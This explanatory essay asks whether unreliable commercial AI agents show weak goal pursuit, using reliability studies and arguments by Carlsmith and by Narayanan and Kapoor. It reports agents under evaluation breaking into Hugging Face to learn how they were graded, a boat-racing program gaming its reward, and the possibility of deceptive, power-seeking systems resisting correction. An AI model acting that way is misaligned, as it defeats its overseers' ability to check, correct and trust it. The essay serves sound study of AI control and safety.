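# Do unreliable commercial AI agents show that AI agency is weak?

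## What are commercial AI agents, and what would coherent goal pursuit look like?

A commercial AI agent is a software product in which a language model carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching a database, filling in a web form, editing a file or sending an email. Unlike a simple chatbot, which stops after replying, an agent receives the result of each action and acts again until the task ends. Companies use these products to answer customers, write code, book travel and buy goods. The products still fail in ways that their owners find hard to predict, and people usually supervise them. Some researchers take this as a reason to see AI as a controllable tool, and some conclude that current systems hardly pursue goals at all. Judging that inference requires care because "agent" and "goal" each have a commercial meaning and a stricter theoretical one.

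Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 widely used products. To be included, an agent had to work with little human oversight, break a high-level objective into steps, change something outside the conversation, and cope with vague instructions across related tasks. Twelve of the products are chat applications with tools, five operate a browser or a device, and thirteen are platforms on which businesses automate their own processes. The index leaves out single-purpose products, so it would exclude a system that only handles returns for one shop, although most people in business would call that system an agent.

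Staufer and colleagues also say that they use verbs like "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computation, without claiming that agents have human-like intentions. Sellers are less careful with such words. OpenAI's *A business leader’s guide to working with agents* describes an agent as a system that can "plan, decide, and act independently to achieve a goal" within limits that people set. In a sales document, "goal" may mean little more than the task the buyer assigns.

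### The model, the scaffold and the loop

A language model assigns probabilities to what might come next in a text, and software draws a continuation from them. On its own, the model cannot look up an order or move money. The scaffold, which is the software around the model, lets it do such things by giving it access to tools. The scaffold sends the model its instructions, a description of each available tool and the history of the task so far. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool (an action), the scaffold runs the tool, adds the result (an observation) to the history and calls the model again.

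OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists the usual conditions for ending this loop as a reply with no tool call, a call to a designated final tool, an error, or reaching a maximum number of turns.

Many products marketed as agents leave the model less freedom than this. *Building effective agents*, from the AI developer Anthropic, reserves the word "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own steps, and calls a system a workflow if programmers have fixed its path in code. The distinction matters for any inference about goals. For example, when a system tries a failed payment three times, the persistence comes from the code if the scaffold has a rule that repeats every failed call, but from the model if the model receives the error message and issues a new request. Someone who sees only the three attempts cannot tell which happened.

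### One refund, from request to database

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built *τ-bench*, which tests customer-service agents in invented shops and airlines, with a second language model playing the customer. Other researchers have since revised the test, which now includes phone support, but *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese counterpart, notes that some invalid tasks remain. One of the original retail tasks shows what a refund involves.

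An invented customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a $54.04 water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair from the same order for the cheapest versions. The model starts with the shop's written policy, a list of tools and her first message. It has to identify her by email address or by name and postcode, even if she offers her customer number. It then requests the order record, and the scaffold supplies the items, prices and status. The policy allows a return only if the status is "delivered".

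The policy also allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so Davis cannot have both. Following the simulated customer's instructions, she has said that in that case she wants whichever saves her more money, and that she wants to hear both amounts. The exchange would save her $41.64, less than the return would, so she should get the return. The agent must tell her both figures, set out the details of the return, and get an explicit yes before the model writes the call that changes the database. The call gives the order number, the item number and a payment method. The tool then sets the order's status to "return requested", and Davis receives an email about sending the bottle back.

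People can step in at several points in this sequence. Davis does so when she confirms. The policy tells the agent to transfer her to a human colleague if it isn't authorized to handle her request. OpenAI advises companies to bring in a person when an agent exceeds a limit on retries, and before risky actions such as large refunds. A company can rate each tool as low, medium or high risk according to what it can change, whether the change can be undone and how much money is at stake. The scaffold can then pause before a high-risk call. All of these are forms of supervision, in which people approve, correct, limit or check what an agent does. Staufer and colleagues use a scale from earlier work on which the user's role runs from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. A manager who signs off refunds above $500 is an approver, while one who reads the logs on Friday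 is closer to an observer.

These safeguards differ in strength. If the model names a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, the tool rejects the call. But the rule that the model must get a yes appears only in the policy, and no code stops a model that skips this step. The test's scoring would also miss the lapse, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge, because it compares the final database with the correct one and checks the replies for the required figures.

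### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time, and researchers usually report it as average accuracy. Reliability is how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely the system does it. An agent that handles Davis's refund request correctly on Monday has shown the capability, but the same request may lead to a different conversation on Tuesday, because software samples the model's words afresh each time and the customer phrases things differently. In one run the model applies the one-return rule, and in another it issues the exchange first and leaves her unable to return the bottle. Reliability also falls as tasks get longer. If a refund takes seven steps and each goes right 97% of the time, independently of the others, the whole refund succeeds about 81% of the time.

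Yao and colleagues separate the two ideas with two measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. It suits work like programming, where a test can pick out the good attempt. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed. This is closer to what a shop needs, since it cannot process a customer's refund several times and keep only the best attempt. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p and the attempts are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. At p = 0.8 and k = 8, pass@k is almost exactly 1 and pass^k is about 0.17.

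Both measures are averages over tasks, and agents with the same average success rate can fail in very different ways. Two agents might each complete 80% of refunds, one by always succeeding on eight of ten kinds of request and always failing on the other two, and the other by succeeding four times in five on every kind. The first agent's pass^8 is 0.8, and a manager can route the two kinds it fails on to staff. The second agent's pass^8 is 0.17, and the manager can't tell which refunds to check.

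*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failure has serious consequences. Consistency means that repeated runs under the same conditions give the same result. Robustness means that performance holds up when conditions change harmlessly, such as when a tool times out, a database returns its fields in another order, or a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Predictability means that the agent's stated confidence matches its accuracy, so it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Safety, in the paper's narrow sense, covers how often an agent breaks its constraints and how bad the consequences are. Sending a refund to the wrong gift card and deleting a customer database are both violations, but the second is much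 more severe.

All four are, according to the paper, independent of raw capability. Its formula for consistent outcomes takes the success rate p on each task and computes (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds scores 1, as does an agent that always fails, while an agent that succeeds half the time gets the lowest score, 0. An incompetent refund agent can therefore be perfectly consistent. The capability-reliability gap, the lag of reliability behind capability, depends on how an agent's successes and failures are spread as well as how many there are.

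### Recognising a goal from outside

Goal-directedness is a separate property, which Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) define in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* as a system's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their measure compares the agent's average score on a task (R) with the score of a policy that acts at random (R₀) and the score the agent would reach if it fully used its relevant abilities (R*).

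GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

A goal-directedness (GD) of 1 means an agent makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. Suppose an agent settles 60 of 100 refund requests correctly, where random action would settle 10. If its abilities would support 60, its GD is 1, despite the 40 failures. If they would support 90, its GD is (60 − 10)/(90 − 10), or about 0.63. In the second case the agent is equally accurate but leaves some of its ability unused, perhaps by skipping an order check that it does well as a separate task. The measure's main weakness is that nobody can directly observe R*, the score an agent's abilities would support. The researchers estimate it by testing the component skills separately and simulating an agent that combines them. A GD above 1 would show that they had misjudged the skills.

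A system pursues a goal coherently when it keeps the same goal over time, across contexts and despite obstacles, and its actions fit together. Effort on a single task is not enough. An observer who cannot see inside the system would look for several signs of coherence.

Persistence is an obvious sign of coherent goal pursuit. Psychologists measure it in people by requiring more work for each successive reward and recording when the subject stops. A refund agent persists when it keeps looking for an order after the first search finds nothing. Repetition alone is poor evidence, though. Everitt and colleagues caution that language models can get stuck repeating the same output, and counting attempts does not distinguish that from deliberate effort. A better sign is a change of method, such as searching by email address after the order number fails.

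Recovery from setbacks is closely related. In one of their tests, a model has to build a tower of 15 blocks that collapses at a height fixed in advance, and the test records whether the model rebuilds or gives up. The refund agent faces a similar setback when a payment method is rejected. An agent still pursuing the refund would ask Davis for another permitted method, while one without a stable aim might end the conversation without issuing the refund.

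Another way to test for a stable goal is to change the surface details of a task but not its substance. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, do this with a model that steers through a grid towards a target square. They mirror the grid, rotate it, or swap the start and the target, none of which changes the difficulty. A customer makes the same kind of change by writing "I want my money back for the bottle" instead of "I'd like to return an item". Engineers run the same kind of test to check robustness, so one observation can be evidence about both reliability and goals, which is partly why the two are easy to confuse.

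An observer could also check whether the agent pursues subgoals because its goal requires them. Identifying Davis matters only because the refund requires it, so an agent that does this before doing anything with the order is fitting its means to an end. Arghal and colleagues put a locked door between the model and its target, with a key elsewhere on the grid. In another version, they remove the door but leave the key, to see whether the model still goes after the key when it has no use. A shop agent would make the same mistake if it updated Davis's address just because it had a tool for updating addresses. Over a long run, the observer would also watch for goal drift, a gradual departure from the assigned goal.

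None of these signs settles which goal a system has. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) examines a widely used definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system is goal-directed towards something to the extent that assuming it optimises for that thing predicts its behaviour well. A mouse that keeps moving towards cheese fits that assumption. But in a maze without cheese, wandering fits it as well as any other behaviour would, and a goal can always be described more finely (this cheese, any cheese, an end to hunger). Likewise, the refund agent's handling of Davis fits the goals of obeying the policy, pleasing the customer and closing the conversation. Only a case where these goals call for different actions, such as an angry customer with no right to a refund, would help an observer much in identifying the agent's goal. Rajcic and Søgaard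 conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, only how well a formal model fits the system. That conclusion seems stronger than their examples require, since well-chosen cases can still rule out some candidate goals.

Arghal and colleagues point out that an agent may fail consistently because it lacks an ability, not because it lacks the goal. Good behaviour can also be misleading if a system with a different aim complies for now because doing so serves that aim. They therefore test the model's behaviour and also examine its internal states.

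### Agentic planning and the argument about power

Arguments about danger from AI rest on a particular kind of agency. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave one of the more careful definitions of it in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He calls it agentic planning: the system uses a model of how the world works to form plans that serve its objectives, and carries them out. His main example is a person planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it. The system can run any algorithm, as long as it comes close enough to choosing actions for their expected outcomes that an observer can predict its behavior by assuming it does. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, qualifies, but a thermostat does not. Neither does a language model that writes a business plan on request but doesn't use the plan to choose its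 own actions.

Carlsmith's definition does not require that the objectives be simple, long-term or constant across circumstances, or that the system plan all the time. An agent that serves one objective in Davis's conversation and a different one in the next would fail the test of coherent goal pursuit, but it might still be planning agentically within each conversation.

Carlsmith adds two conditions for the danger he has in mind. The system must outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as hacking or scientific research, and it must have strategic awareness, meaning that the models it plans with represent what would follow from gaining or losing power. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the Go board. The language model in a refund agent may have learned a lot about money, managers and shutdowns, but on Carlsmith's account that knowledge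 counts only if the system uses it to make plans. Carlsmith argues that a system with all three properties has a reason to gain and keep power, because power helps with almost any objective, and that if its objectives are faulty, it also has a reason to resist the people trying to correct it.

That reasoning barely applies to systems that do not pursue objectives. A malfunctioning refund system might pay out thousands of dollars in error, but it would not try to stop the shop from switching it off, and Carlsmith thinks that harm from systems that do not seek power is easier to contain. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, treat coherent, goal-directed behaviour as a key prerequisite for AI systems to pursue unintended goals. If the agents now on sale do not pursue goals coherently, arguments about AI seeking power would be weaker, at least as applied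 to systems of the present kind. Versions like Carlsmith's, which allow objectives to change from one setting to the next, would be weakened less than versions that assume a single fixed aim.

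## What do the sceptics claim, and how does their argument run?

People draw three conclusions from the failures of commercial agents, often without distinguishing them. The deployment claim is that companies cannot yet leave agents alone with important work. The agency claim is that today's agents pursue goals weakly. The risk claim is that danger from AI systems' own goals is therefore remote. A shop manager who has watched an agent refund the wrong order has some evidence for the deployment claim, but the other two claims need extra premises. The best-known account of AI as a controllable tool supports control with a different argument that does not use those premises.

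That account is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published through the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Narayanan leads a team at Princeton University that evaluates AI agents, and Kapoor worked with him on the reliability measures of Rabanser and colleagues. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed economies without becoming actors in their own right. They present the idea as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. They write that AI is "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", and contrast this with the picture of AI as something like a separate species. They say they are stating a worldview, not defending a proposition against every objection, and describing what they take to be the median outcome.

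The word "sceptic" only partly fits Narayanan and Kapoor, who warn readers in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) not to take them for AI sceptics. They expect profound effects on work, at the more aggressive end of what economists predict, but doubt that AI will gain power that people cannot check. When the release of OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, interest in their essay surged. They found this strange because they had predicted slow effects on society "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so a weak model did not support their view any more than a breakthrough would count against it.

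### Where unreliable agents enter the essay

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay briefly discusses agents in a part about the speed of progress. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and other games by playing against itself, with self-driving cars. Both improve through a loop in which a better system gathers better experience, which improves it further. This took AlphaZero a few hours, but it has taken self-driving cars more than two decades because crashes are harmful and safety limits how far developers can scale up each round.

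They call the result a "capability-reliability gap" and describe it as a major barrier to useful agents. Booking travel or answering customers is far less dangerous than driving, but mistakes are still expensive enough that companies can't let agents learn on the job. For example, a shop will not accept ten thousand wrong refunds to train a better refund agent.

Goals play no part in this reasoning, as another of the sceptics' examples shows more clearly. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had been using information that depended on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. The tool was badly unreliable for reasons unrelated to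 how strongly it pursued any goal.

The guide separates the economic argument, which is about barriers to adoption, from the safety argument, which is about control. It says the two overlap little and that a reader can accept one and reject the other. Unreliability bears mostly on the economic argument. An agent's bungled booking therefore supports the sceptics' view that adoption will be slow, but it is little evidence about whether people could control a much better agent.

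### Capability, power and control

The safety argument replaces "intelligence" with capability and power, where power means the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because knowledge and tools have increased what they can do. The fear is that rising capability gives AI systems more power, and that more power leads to a loss of human control.

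Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but they think people can intervene to keep more capable systems from gaining power. By their account, people who expect superintelligence doubt that anyone can do this with an arbitrarily capable system, and so rely on alignment, which means changing the system itself to make it less likely to act against people's interests.

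The refund agent illustrates how an AI system could become more capable without gaining power. The model behind it might be able to run the shop's accounts, but the scaffold gives it a tool for returns and none for payroll. A better model in the same scaffold would have the same tools. On this view, many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, and it cannot remove them by becoming more capable. The argument is weakest where a system can use its capability to gain access that nobody gave it, most obviously by hacking.

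Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI acting alone with people using AI, and see no useful sense in which the AI is more intelligent. They grant that machines win where speed is decisive, as in chess. For real-world tasks of that kind, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools and people run the overall system. They make two testable predictions: that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction matters for control because a system that could persuade its supervisors to do anything would defeat many safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor say control is more tractable if the worry about superhuman persuasion proves unfounded.

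Narayanan and Kapoor list many ways to keep control of AI agents, mostly borrowed from older fields. Least privilege, a rule from computer security, gives a system only the access its task requires. Fail-safes and circuit breakers, from safety engineering, stop operations when some measure passes a threshold. Companies can audit agents before and after release, monitor them as they run, and make their actions reversible. They can also use simpler, more reliable AI systems to watch more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor are doubtful about having a person approve every action, because they think this either turns into rubber-stamping or loses out to a less safe competitor. They are equally doubtful about leaving safety decisions to an aligned model.

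These methods, such as a cap on daily refunds, would work both on a refund agent with no stable aim and on one that pursued refunds single-mindedly. The case for control therefore does not depend on agents staying weak, but it does depend on companies using the methods. Narayanan and Kapoor expected market forces, supported by regulation, to lead companies to use them, because poorly controlled AI would be too error-prone to make business sense. Unreliability helps their safety argument here, since owners have a reason to keep watch when agents make errors. But that help may not last if errors become rarer. An owner has much less reason to watch an agent that goes wrong once a year than one that goes wrong every morning, even if the yearly error is a disaster.

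### Misalignment as a speculative risk

Narayanan and Kapoor define misaligned AI as AI that acts against the intent of its developer or user although nobody means harm. The system works as designed or commanded, but the design or command failed to capture what people wanted. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they consider, meaning that it is unknown whether the risk is real and research might show that it is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and more measurement settled the matter. A 10% estimate for nuclear war in the next decade is different because it mostly reflects events that are still undecided.

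A risk can be speculative in this sense without being small, and astronomers were right to track the asteroid YR4. So the essay does not call the danger of misalignment remote, even in its firmest language.

Narayanan and Kapoor also appeal to reliability in their reply to a famous thought experiment, in which an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They argue that organisations give a system consequential work only after it has performed reliably on lesser work, so a system without common sense would never be given such work.

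This filter catches systems that fail visibly, but it is less useful against deceptive alignment, where a system behaves well until it has power. The authors acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they regard it as an engineering problem. They argue that developers can inspect a model's internal workings, use AI to help detect deception, and add defences outside the model. These replies are about how to catch a deceptive system, and none depends on the system's goals being weak.

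In one passage of the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor come close to arguing from poor performance to low danger. Training an agent by reinforcement learning, which rewards behaviour that scores well, can go wrong when developers use a single objective over a long period. A boat-racing program trained this way learned to circle one area, hitting the same targets for points, instead of finishing the race. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such agents to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended real situations, but they confine the remark to this one way of building agents. The boat example also fits poorly with the claim that AI agency is weak, because the program pursued points persistently even though it raced badly.

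### Two properties out of three

Narayanan stated the deployment claim most sharply in a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul in July 2026. In the annotated transcript, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he says that for now an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose (people can instruct it to do different tasks), being able to work in high-stakes settings, and being automated.

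Each pair of properties describes a familiar kind of product. A coding agent whose output an engineer reviews before release is general-purpose and does high-stakes work, but it isn't automated. An agent that sorts someone's holiday photographs unattended is general-purpose and automated, but little is at stake. Reactor control software is automated and high-stakes, but engineers built it for one job.

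Narayanan's claim is best read as saying that nobody can yet combine all three properties and get acceptable results. He mentions that some companies rushed to buy general-purpose agents and leave them alone with important work, and are now discovering the consequences, including legal liability when an agent deletes production data. A general-purpose agent that handled a bank's loan decisions unsupervised for a year, with no more errors than good staff make, would count against this claim.

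He bases the claim on his team's measurements, in which accuracy rose dramatically over roughly two years of model releases while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. He also hopes that reliability will keep improving and that automation will become easier, so he treats the claim as temporary, though he does not say when it will stop holding.

The keynote also gives a reason not to treat inconsistency as a sign of weak agency. Narayanan distinguishes automation agents, which should do the same thing every time, from collaboration agents, which work alongside a person. Someone using an agent for creative writing wants it to explore different possibilities and be unpredictable. He thinks developers should build and train the two kinds differently, and complains that the industry does not. Some of the variation that makes an agent bad at automation may therefore come from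 training that suits collaboration.

Part of his case is explicitly about what people should do. He compares the future knowledge worker to a crane operator, who controls the machine that does the lifting. If AI systems came to own companies and to hire and fire people, he says, that would already be dystopian, whether or not the systems were aligned. Evidence that some agent strongly pursues goals would not answer this argument, because the argument is about what people should hand over to AI.

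### From failed tasks to remote danger, step by step

The full argument from agent failures to safety is a composite, and it runs as follows.

1. Commercial agents often fail, unpredictably, at tasks that they complete on other occasions.
2. Nobody can sensibly leave a general-purpose system that fails unpredictably alone with work in which mistakes are costly.
3. So companies cannot yet leave agents alone with important work (the deployment claim).
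4. A system that held a goal steadily and used its abilities to reach it would not fail in this way.
5. So today's agents pursue goals weakly (the agency claim).
6. An AI system's own goals are dangerous only if it pursues them strongly.
7. Agents will stay weak in this respect for a long time, or will change slowly enough for people to notice and respond.
8. So danger from AI systems' own goals is remote (the risk claim).

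Narayanan and Kapoor argue for the steps up to the deployment claim. They do not argue that a steady pursuer of goals would fail less erratically. The inference from unreliable products to weak agency depends on that step, which is also the most doubtful. By Everitt and colleagues' measure, an agent that often fails can still be fully goal-directed if it does as well as its abilities allow. Anyone defending the step about erratic failure has to show that the failures come from unused ability or a shifting aim.

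Readers can still easily read the agency claim into the essay, which rejects "the notion of AI itself as an agent in determining its future". In context, this is a rejection of technological determinism, the idea that a technology sets its own course regardless of what institutions do. That is a thesis about history and society, and it leaves open whether a program can steer towards a goal within a task.

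Their own argument for control needs different premises.

1. AI capabilities will probably keep rising.
2. A capable system threatens human control only if it also gains power.
3. How much power it gains depends largely on limits outside the system, such as access, law and the practices of organisations.
4. People know enough ways to set those limits, and have reason to use them.
5. So people can keep control of highly capable AI.

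The strength of an agent's goals is not on this list. Proof that today's agents have weak goals would make the conclusion easier to accept, but the argument does not need it, and proof of strong goals would not refute the conclusion. The argument fails if companies do not set the outside limits, or if a system is capable enough to get past them. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a published reply from AI Futures Project, disputes, among other things, the claim that control without alignment is enough.

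### What the authors changed in September 2026

Both kinds of failure became less hypothetical in the summer of 2026. Agents that OpenAI was evaluating reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation graded them. Kapoor and Narayanan responded in AI as Normal Technology that September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, which revises several of their earlier positions.

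The sceptics write that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They argue that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and that OpenAI did not use them. This weakens the premise that people have enough reason to set limits, at least where nobody enforces them. They now want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and standards for how AI companies govern themselves.

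They also admit that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models. The 2025 guide had stated that benefits and risks "are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". The agents that attacked Hugging Face were under evaluation, so the gradual trust-building that would have stopped the paperclip robot did not protect anyone. Their third admission is that they underplayed jaggedness, the unevenness of AI ability across fields, and so underestimated how quickly AI could improve at tasks like cyberattack.

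They also sound less optimistic about control than before. In 2025 they thought that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". In 2026 they called controlling AI agents an unsolved problem, and said that people will be able to control increasingly capable agents only with enough investment in control. They still think extra money would do more good in control than in alignment.

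They also concede something on agency, though they do not present it as a concession. They say cyberattack has unusual properties that let agents carry it out autonomously, so they no longer treat agents as needing a person to operate them in every consequential field. They keep a hypothesis of continuity. In their account, rogue behaviour became visible and notorious while agents were still far from causing serious harm and "incompetent at hiding their traces". Weakness has a new role in this version of the argument. It gives people time to respond, whatever the agents are aiming at, until agents learn to cover their tracks.

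### Other sceptics

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, predicted at the start of 2025 that companies would hype agents all year and that the products would stay far from reliable outside narrow uses. In August he judged that they had mostly been a dud. He argues that language models imitate how people talk about tasks without building a dependable model of the world in which the tasks take place. If he is right, this bears directly on agency, because agentic planning, as Carlsmith defines it, requires a model of how the world works. But Marcus does not go on to make the risk claim. He signed the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he has campaigned for regulation since.

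Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do most of the work that people do, was about a decade away. He objected to talk of a "year of agents" and expected a decade of them instead. He judged agents by whether one would hire them as employees or interns, and said they did not work well enough because, for example, they could not remember what they were taught from one day to the next or use a computer dependably.

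This is the deployment claim with a forecast added, and Karpathy based it on a set of abilities he thought agents lacked. He soon revised part of it. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents had basically not worked before December 2025 and had basically worked since, partly because of their coherence and tenacity over long tasks. Those qualities are close to what an observer would look for as signs of coherent goal pursuit.

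The claim that AI agency is weak appears most plainly in commentary on the 2026 incidents. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that cases like Hugging Face offer little evidence that agents act "of their own volition". It also doubts that AI is close to consciousness or to acting on its own motivations. It does not conclude that AI is safe, because software can do terrible damage without being autonomous or self-aware. Its two writers made their careers in environmental policy and disclaim any expertise in AI.

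The sceptics' wording combines the question of whether an agent has motives of its own with the question of whether it can plan and pursue a goal, and these are better kept apart. AlphaGo meets Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning without any volition. An agent could fail every test for motives of its own and still keep pursuing an assigned goal despite repeated obstacles.

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) instead objects to the word "rogue", calling it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits headlines and obscures important issues. It also reports that increasingly worried researchers want AI development to slow down. Ken Archer and Nobel Suhendra's essay *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, 2026), published in the magazine Noema on 1 October, has the subtitle "But they still pose risks."

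Some philosophical doubts about AI agency don't come from product failures. Rajcic and Søgaard, for instance, point to problems with the definition of goal-directedness and doubt that it can be measured. Their argument doesn't support inferring weak goals from failed refunds, because nobody can report that commercial agents have little goal-directedness without being able to measure it.

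## How unreliable are agents when a task is repeated or reworded?

The deployment claim, that companies cannot yet leave agents alone with important work, needs evidence that agents fail at tasks they are able to do. The most detailed evidence comes from Rabanser and colleagues in Narayanan and Kapoor's team at Princeton. They released their study in February 2026 and published a corrected version at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. They tested whether an agent that completes a task completes it again under the same conditions, and whether it still succeeds when the request is reworded or a tool malfunctions.

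### Two tests, run many times

The final version covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model worked as an agent on two sets of tasks. The first was 165 questions from GAIA, which people usually answer correctly but which require an agent to browse the web, read files and run code. Each question has one short right answer. The second was 26 tasks from the airline half of τ-bench, where customers want to book, change or cancel flights. The Princeton team left out the other 24 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues (2025) had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys.

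In the paper's tests, every agent attempts every task five times under identical conditions. For another set of runs, a language model, GPT-4o, rewrites each request five times in the way people type, with abbreviations, typos and missing capitals. A formal question about the population of a capital city, for example, then ends in "latest census pls". In a separate set, software makes a fifth of the agent's tool calls go wrong, mostly with timeouts and server errors. In a further set, software changes the format of the data, so that a departure at "14:00:00" becomes "2:00 PM" and the fields have new names.

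After each task, the agent also rates how confident it is that it succeeded, from 0 to 100. GPT-4o reads the record of each run, marks any rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check, and rates how serious they were.

From all this, Rabanser and colleagues calculate twelve measures, grouped under the four dimensions of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The overall reliability score is the average of the first three dimensions. They report safety separately because an average can hide rare but severe failures. For example, Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from March 2024, broke at least one rule in 64% of its τ-bench runs, but averaging in its poor safety score would have lowered its overall reliability only from 0.70 to 0.66.

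Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user did not intend, so high scores on all twelve measures would not show that it has the right goals.

### Scoring consistency

Outcome consistency is the measure closest to the everyday complaint that an agent works one day and not the next. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, the variance of its results is p(1 − p), which is largest, at ¼, when p is ½. The paper's formula comes from dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1:

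C = 1 − p(1 − p)/¼ = (2p − 1)²

The score for a whole test is the average of C over its tasks.

Two agents with 70% accuracy can get different scores. If one always solves the same 70% of tasks and never solves the others, p is 1 or 0 for every task and the agent scores 1. If the other has a 70% chance of solving each task, it scores (1.4 − 1)² = 0.16. In five attempts at each task, this second agent would solve 99.8% of tasks at least once, but only 17% all five times.

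The team has to estimate p from a few runs, which makes an agent look more consistent than it is. The expected score from K runs is (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K. With five runs, the second agent would score about 0.33 on average, twice its true value. An agent that succeeded half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0.

The first version of the study, the February preprint, had a different error that made its consistency scores too low instead of too high. It used a variance formula meant for small samples drawn from a larger population, which made the variance K/(K − 1) times too large. For every task with mixed results, the score then came out negative, and the software set it to 0. An agent that succeeded four times out of five therefore got the same score as one that succeeded twice. Four readers independently noticed the mistake, and the final version uses (2p − 1)².

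### The same task, run again

The paper's companion website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, lists the team's scores. Averaged over the two tests, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% across the 15 agents, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The table below compares three of the models in more detail, using figures from four of the tracker's pages: *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and, for GAIA, *Benchmark*.

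| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **τ-bench** | | | |
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Runs with no rule broken | 36% | 95% | 94% |
| **GAIA** | | | |
| Accuracy | 12.9% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
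| Outcome consistency | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Calibration | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.91 |

On GAIA, GPT-5.5 answered almost twice as many questions correctly as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released four months earlier, but its outcome consistency barely changed. The phrase "capability-reliability gap" describes this pattern, which isn't universal. Gemini 3.5 Flash, listed on Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, reached 79% accuracy on GAIA with an outcome consistency of 0.84, up from 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Flash about a year earlier.

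Claude 3 Haiku also scored 0.84 on GAIA, with 13% accuracy, because it kept failing the same questions. This helps explain one of the study's more surprising findings, that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task and so vary more from run to run. That may be true, but some of the effect is arithmetic. An agent that is right 13% of the time cannot score below 0.55, however its successes are spread across questions, while one that is right 63% of the time can score as low as 0.07.

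GAIA results broken down by difficulty support the same conclusion. For most models, consistency rises or falls steadily as the questions get harder. One might expect it to be lowest at middling difficulty, since an agent should be more consistent on questions it nearly always gets right or wrong. Rabanser and colleagues think the models that become more consistent on harder questions do so because they fail more uniformly.

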